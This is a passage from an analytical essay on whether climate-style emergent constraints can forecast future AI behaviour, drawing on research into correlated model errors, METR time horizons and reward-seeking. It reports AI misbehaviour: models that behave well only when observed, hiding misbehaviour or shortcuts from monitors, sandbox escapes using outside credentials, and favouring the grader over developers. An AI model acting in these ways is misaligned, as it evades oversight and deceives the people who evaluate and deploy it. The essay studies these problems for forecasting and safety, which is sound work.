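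General capability confounds comparisons across AI models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites research in which a single component, interpreted as general capability, largely explained performance across benchmarks. Low clouds had a similar role in CMIP5, where almost anything that correlated with ECS also correlated with them. If an honesty score and some later behaviour each have a correlation of 0.8 with general capability and nothing else in common, they will still have a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Release dates add a second problem because newer models are more capable. Anything that has changed steadily over the years, such as the typical length of an answer, will also seem to predict whatever capability predicts. A CMIP ensemble mostly avoids this second problem because its members are roughly the same age.

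### What takes the place of Earth

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | A few dozen climate models | Existing AI models |
| Observable | A present-day quantity, such as the loss of spring snow | A score on a test that researchers can run now |
| Response | ECS | Behaviour in wide use, or at a higher level of capability |
| Source of each model's response | A 150-year simulation | Only what the model has already done |
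| Target | Earth | A system that does not exist yet |
| Observable for the target | Instruments can measure it today | Nobody can measure it until the system exists |

The main difference is that every climate model can be run into the future. The resulting ECS may be wrong for Earth, but it is known for that model, so each model supplies a complete point on the scatter plot. An AI model doesn't simulate its successors, so running it for longer shows more of its own behaviour but not what a system ten times as capable would do. A forecaster who wants to predict that system's behaviour therefore has no points to plot.

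A more modest version of the problem does have complete data points. A developer about to release a model wants to predict from tests how it will behave with millions of users. For earlier models, the developer has both the test scores and a record of how those models behaved after release. The difficulty is scale. As Anthropic points out, tests might cover thousands of examples, while deployment covers vastly more. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 5,000 conversations will miss it about 95 per cent of the time, and a billion conversations will include it about 10,000 times. Predicting that number would be very useful, but the forecast would be about a model that already exists.

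### How AI does on the conditions

A usable constraint first needs an observable that varies widely across models and can be determined precisely for each one. AI models' test scores usually vary widely, at least until a test becomes too easy. They are also easy to determine precisely, because researchers can repeat a test thousands of times, while a climate centre may be able to do only a few runs.

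But repetition removes only random error. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent, when it is connected to software that lets it use tools and act. A model might also be able to tell training from real use. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes the case of a deceptive model that behaves well only when observed. Climate scientists have many problems with their instruments, but the climate does not behave differently because it is being observed.

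AI does much worse on the requirement that the target lie inside the range of the models. People want forecasts about future systems mainly because those systems will be more capable than any present one, so the forecasts have to extrapolate. The usual error bar widens outside the range of present models, but it still assumes a linear relationship, and there are reasons to expect the relationship to curve. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds mixed evidence on whether the known causes of misaligned behaviour get easier or harder to deal with as systems improve. It adds that more capable systems could in principle learn the wrong lessons from training in ways that weaker ones can't.

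The models should also differ widely in the response being predicted. For the most serious failures they hardly differ, because none of them has ever failed in that way. A line fitted to all those zeros is flat and predicts zero for any future system, with no scatter and a tiny error bar. Researchers therefore use a milder behaviour as a stand-in, but then someone also has to verify that it is related to the serious failure.

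Climate models disagree about clouds, but they share equations for fluid motion that physicists have tested independently and that also hold for Earth. That is a large part of the reason to expect a relationship found across climate models to hold for the real climate. AI models also have much in common, including similar architectures and overlapping training data, but nobody has equations that predict how a model will behave after training, let alone equations known to hold for its successors. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* concludes that such predictions still rely on heuristics from empirical studies.

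An emergent constraint requires a single relationship to fit all the models, which is doubtful when training methods keep changing. If the older models in a sample learned mostly by imitating text, and the newer ones also learned from rewards for completing tasks, fitting one line to both groups raises the same problem as fitting one line to carbon-cycle models with and without nitrogen. The problem is probably more severe for AI models, because a change in training can alter the behaviour that researchers are trying to predict.

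Finally, the target has to follow the same relationship as the models in the sample. A future AI system clearly can't be treated as just one more model, since it will be stronger than every model in the sample and trained differently from most of them. Williamson and Sansom question that treatment even for Earth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes substantial uncertainty about which new capabilities will emerge. The textbook error bar is therefore too narrow, by an amount nobody knows how to calculate.

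### Training against the test

Climate modellers can tune their models towards a published constraint, although in 2020 Williamson and colleagues had not yet seen this reduce the spread of an ensemble. But tuning the models does not change the snow or cloud measured on Earth.

AI developers train the target itself, often while looking at the test results. Suppose that in the tight line from the six imaginary models, ŷ = 1.58 + 0.52x, x is now a test score for some bad habit and y is how often the habit appears in real use. A new model scores 4, so the line predicts 3.66. The developer then trains the model until it scores 2, and the prediction falls to 2.62. If the habit has become that much rarer in real use, the new prediction is correct. If the model has only learned to pass this test, y is still 3.66, and the developer's response to the forecast has made it less accurate.

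This danger is familiar in AI research. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, warn that repeated rounds of safety training can overfit to the tests that revealed the failures, and may even teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training, but using scores on those tests to choose between versions of a model can still cause some overfitting to them.

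### Nine models, about two votes

AI models far outnumber climate models, but this is less of an advantage than it seems because many are variants of one another. One public leaderboard hosts more than 2,000 AI models, compared with a few dozen climate models in each generation. As *PhyloLM* (2024) points out, developers often build on training data or initial weights from earlier models, much as climate centres reuse code.

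Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how similar the models are by comparing their mistakes. When two of the 71 models tested on one set of multiple-choice questions were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, agreed on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The team knew of no publicly stated link between those two models, whereas climate scientists knew that FIO-ESM and CCSM4 shared most of their code.

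More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by luck. Their measure has the form

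κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

so a simple version of it would be 0.5 for two such models that matched on 91 per cent of questions. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

This is awkward for forecasters because the strongest models are the most relevant to future systems and also the least independent of each other. But if models become more alike as they improve, the next one may resemble the current best, which would make it easier to predict.

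Kohli turned this kind of overlap into a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. With k models and an average correlation φ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

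The average correlation between the models' errors, φ, was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Adding more models with the same average correlation barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Other studies have found much the same. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by this measure. *SynthAVE* (2026) got about 2.6 from 21 combinations of models and prompts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of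 three companies' models in forecasting events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Putting 2.2 straight into the t formula as the number of independent models would be a mistake, because a low number of votes is mainly evidence of errors that every model shares equally, and those leave the correlation between x and y unchanged. The number of independent points falls because models in the same family resemble each other more than they resemble other models. In *SynthAVE* the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so most of the overlap was shared by all the models. The effective number also depends on what researchers measure. Li and colleagues got 4.2 to 6.5 for the same 32 models when they counted how many different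 directions the errors took. All these studies concern mistakes on questions or judgements, so they are only indirect evidence about traits such as deceptiveness.

### Two hundred tests and a dozen models

The number of independent points matters most when researchers have many tests to choose from. Suppose a laboratory has recorded some unwanted behaviour in 12 models and searches 200 test measures for any that correlate with it beyond ±0.7. Suppose also that none of the measures is really connected with the behaviour.

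If the 12 models are independent, t is 3.1 and each measure has a 1.1 per cent chance of passing, so about 2 of the 200 will pass by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 90 per cent. If the 12 are near-copies from five families and amount to 5 independent models, t falls to 1.7, each measure's chance of passing rises to 19 per cent, and about 38 will pass by luck. Dividing the usual 5 per cent significance threshold by 200 would raise the correlation needed to about 0.87 with 12 independent models, and to more than 0.99 with 5.

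A climate scientist told Williamson and Sansom by email that "nobody publishes an emergent constraint that doesn't correlate". The same selection bias arises if a laboratory tries 200 early-warning tests and reports only the best one.

### What AI researchers can do that climate scientists can't

AI forecasters do have the large advantage of soon finding out whether they were right, because new AI systems arrive within months. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* registered its fitted curves in advance and committed to reporting how well they predicted later models, so the method could not be quietly adjusted afterwards.

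In this respect, AI forecasting is closer to weather forecasting. Meteorologists use archives of past forecasts to correct new ones, a practice that Williamson and colleagues describe as a relative of emergent constraints. AI forecasters could build a similar archive, but it would go out of date faster because AI training changes over time, while the physics of the atmosphere does not.

AI researchers can also run experiments on the kind of system they want to predict, whereas climate scientists can change the clouds in a model but not on Earth. For example, AI researchers can train copies of one model on different data and compare the results, which separates the effect of the data from other differences between models.

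Chen and colleagues trained 17 models on datasets chosen from a pool of 32, some harmless and some containing a narrow flaw, such as flattery in business advice. Before and after training, they measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. They also built a forecasting system to predict which kinds would increase. To imitate the real problem, they developed the system on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using training data that was also new to the system. Given one case where the misbehaviour increased and one where it didn't, the system assigned a higher probability to the first about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

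Most of the system's skill came from an AI that read the training data and rated how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. Forecasters that instead saw how weaker models had turned out after training on the same data did less well. An emergent constraint would use a present-day score, but a model's own score before training was no use by itself, at 41 per cent on the same scale. That may be partly because a model that already misbehaves has less room to get worse.

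Experiments can also help with explanations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examined 12 settings in which models began to misbehave broadly after training on narrowly harmful data. The further a new prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representation, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. Researchers could calculate that distance before the harmful training began. This is still a correlation, but it concerns a specific step in how the behaviour spreads, and other researchers can test it on new models.

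These experiments are small compared with the training of companies' main models. Chen's team used 1,000 examples per dataset and one training method, and used multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for behaviour in open conversation. Frequent checking also works only for behaviour that is common and survivable enough to observe in one model and correct in the next. A forecaster can't build a track record on failures that appear only above some level of capability, or on failures too damaging to allow even once.

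## How have predictions from AI trends fared on later models?

Forecasters already have a track record on capabilities and on milder kinds of misbehaviour. Their capability forecasts have mostly got the direction right, and sometimes the details, but progress was much faster than the best-known trend implied. Predictions about behaviour are fewer and have much less support so far.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

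*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* was an early and careful test of such predictions. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, then tried to predict the scores of 30 models trained with more. They chose four tasks, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, that other researchers had called "emergent" because weak models do little better than guess at them and strong ones suddenly succeed.

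The curves predicted the rise well, even on tasks that the weaker models could barely do. Training compute alone predicted it much less accurately, because some model families get more capability than others from the same compute. However, the team had to lower the cutoff for the arithmetic tasks because too many of the models below it were already close to perfect.

They registered their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B, which was far larger than any model used to fit the curves. The predictions held. This was a cleaner test than most climate constraints have had, but it covered only four months and models of much the same kind. A separate test, on how well models work as agents, was smaller. They held back GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other, so its success amounts to three correct predictions.

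Other trends from that period reversed. In 2022 a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected 11 tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. In one, models judged whether a bet had been worth taking, and larger models were more easily misled when a good bet happened to lose. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) then tested models with five times as much training compute. Performance still fell with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six, it fell and then rose again, so a line fitted to the smaller models would have sloped the wrong way for the largest.

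### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

The most closely watched trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced a measure called the time horizon. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. Then they ran 13 AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model, which can be written as

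P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Horizons for 80 per cent success were about a fifth of h, which implies a k of about 0.86. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed at about 35 per cent of two-hour tasks and 12 per cent of ten-hour ones. Task length measures how hard a task is for people, and the AI usually works for much less time than that.

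In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The leading horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, though Kwa and colleagues noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the possible faster rate as one doubling every four months.

The next result to compare these with came in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table extends the earlier rates over the 20 months in between, starting from 50 minutes.

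| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Trend from 2019 to early 2025 | About 6 hours |
| 162 days | Fast end of METR's confidence interval for the long-run trend | About 11 hours |
| 4 months | Possible speed-up in 2024 | About 27 hours |

The headline trend was too low by a factor of more than four. (If the trend starts from a full hour, which METR's later re-measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports, the first row becomes about 7 hours.) Its confidence interval did not help much, because it described how precisely the data fixed one steady rate, and the rate changed. The faster rate was almost exactly right, but choosing it in March 2025 would have meant trusting about one year of data over six years of data, which many careful forecasters would not have done.

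Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster of AI progress, faced the same choice early in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes Cotra's forecast for the end of that year. The longer trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher median of 24, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. About a month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra concluded that the forecast had been too low. But the 27 hours reported in November is close to the original median.

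### New tasks, new numbers

That agreement is partly luck, because METR changed the tasks between the forecast and the result, after its old set had become too easy. Since May 2026, METR's page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. The November figures come from a set with longer and harder tasks.

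The old and new series do not form one continuous trend. A rise from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, slower than the original trend, while METR's own analysis gives 3.6 months. The most likely reason is that a model's measured horizon depends on the tasks used. METR (2026) had already seen this in January, when it expanded its task set from 170 to 228. The estimated horizon fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take people at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

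METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Such an error would shift the trend line up or down without changing its slope, which at the current pace would bring forward or delay the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months. A bias that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects there is one, since METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks, but could not test for it without more data.

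Each doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. This could explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024, when leading models were moving through that range, but not the growth since then, which has all been above it.

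Gregory Lewis (2026), not the Lewis who criticized climate constraints, objects more broadly in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. On this view, claims that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting a wall" depend on the measure. I think this is right about the shape of a curve, but it matters less for a forecast of the measure itself. We can check a prediction of a 24-hour horizon without knowing how much cleverer a 24-hour model is.

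### Why the old rate broke

The rate changed after developers began, in about 2024, to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A fourth measure showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

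The extra speed might not last if reinforcement learning caused it. In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast that horizons, then growing tenfold a year, would likely return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

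Another possible cause is that AI now helps to build AI. METR studied this at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

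Time horizons don't show the same jump. Their current doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The tasks differ, so this is weak evidence against a recent acceleration, but it shows how much the answer depends on the measure. If AI is speeding up its own development, predictions that assume a fixed rate from the past will tend to underestimate progress.

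### Test tasks and real work

A time horizon can follow its trend and still be a poor guide to what people want to know, such as how much research an AI could do unaided. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, though the November update added some that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

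In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80 per cent success, the horizons that forecasters infer from a general capability index were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best models of September 2026, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes.

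Some of that gap comes from the inference. METR's measured 27 hours is for 50 per cent success. If the 80 per cent horizon is still about five times shorter, it is a little over 5 hours, which is still more than 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Another part may come from whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to make real repairs to METR's own code. METR's horizons use outsiders' times, so they would look several times too long to anyone using maintainers' times.

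A forecaster could correct for a constant difference by dividing by 25, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Four months is a short period, and, as Naam discusses, some internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. If the difference in growth persists, though, no fixed correction will convert the trend on test tasks into the trend on real work.

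### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with general capability across dozens of models and found that many of them correlated strongly with both capability and training compute. Scores on those benchmarks would be easy to forecast, but a developer could also present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which is what the title means. The line between safety and capability can be blurred. Ruan's team, for example, used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, as one of the benchmarks from which they calculated general capability.

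If a safety score has a correlation of 0.9 with capability, capability accounts for 81 per cent of the score's variance, and anyone who can forecast capability can forecast the score fairly well. But the forecast is very little help in judging whether a model is safer than expected for its capability. Ren's team therefore wants safety research to pursue goals that can be separated from general capability. Those goals are also harder to predict, because the capability trend, the most reliable in AI, no longer helps.

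Behaviour can also change abruptly between two closely related models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Anthropic's Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1 per cent. A forecast of no change would have been more than 12 times too high, and a forecast that the behaviour would grow with capability would have been even further off. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and Mythos 5.2 said so more often than other recent Claude models, which makes it harder to tell how far the fall extends to real use.

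Training can improve a score without much improving the behaviour the score is meant to track. Google described such a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share of all shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Before the penalty, openly discussed shortcuts would have been a reasonable observable, since they made up most of the total. Afterwards, a forecaster who assumed they still made up the same share would have overestimated how much the total had fallen.

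### Does training make models seek reward?

Some researchers have tried to predict models' behaviour from an explanation of how training works, hoping that the explanation will also hold for later models. They mainly study reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards, even against the wishes of its users or developers. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers during training or testing. A reward-seeking model is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

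Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of one model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and the developer preferred another. In the second copy's, the preferences were swapped. The team then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

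grader gap = (rate of the first style in copy 1) − (rate of the first style in copy 2)

If copy 1 uses that style 70 per cent of the time and copy 2 uses it 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. The gap would be near zero for a model that followed neither authority, and negative for one that followed the developer.

They applied this to several stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, a version without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late stages. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, so the later versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone. The late version's honesty also depended much more on the grader preferences described in the documents it had read. In one test it had to promise a supervisor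 not to use a restricted tool that the task required, and whether it kept the promise varied with those documents.

To check the method, the team measured a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks. Its gap on one coding style was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model, so the measure responds to something like the intended trait. The trend is less certain, because successive stages of one training run are far from independent, much like a climate model and its direct successor.

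Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. The first outside attempt to repeat their result, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. This was one small replication, done during a course, on a different model with a different training run, but the trend has so far failed its only test on a second family of models.

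### A theory of which habits spread

A theory could explain why one model developed the trait and another did not. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

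As an invented example, suppose a narrow trick that works in only one kind of task starts with a weight of 0.1, and reward-seeking, which works in every kind, starts with 0.001. Each round of training doubles the weight of whatever succeeded. After eight rounds on one kind of task, both have doubled eight times, so the trick still has 100 times the weight of reward-seeking. Now spread the eight rounds over eight kinds of task, each with its own trick. Each trick doubles once, to 0.2, while reward-seeking doubles eight times, to 0.256, and overtakes them. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* shows the same pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to win, but enough variety can always make up for a low starting weight.

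Van der Weij's team has checked the framework on several training setups, but this does not establish whether it can forecast the next generation of large models. The theory behind Cox's temperature constraint failed because of an assumption about the models rather than its physics, and the framework could fail in a similar way. In real training, for instance, developers may penalise reward-seeking when they see it, or a narrow trick may earn more reward than the general strategy.

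Researchers could test the prediction directly by training copies of one open model with the same computing power, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and measuring the grader gap in each. The gap should be larger in the copies with more varied training. If Olmo 3's training was narrower than o3's, the theory might also explain why the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, but that explanation came after the result and would need the same experiment to support it.
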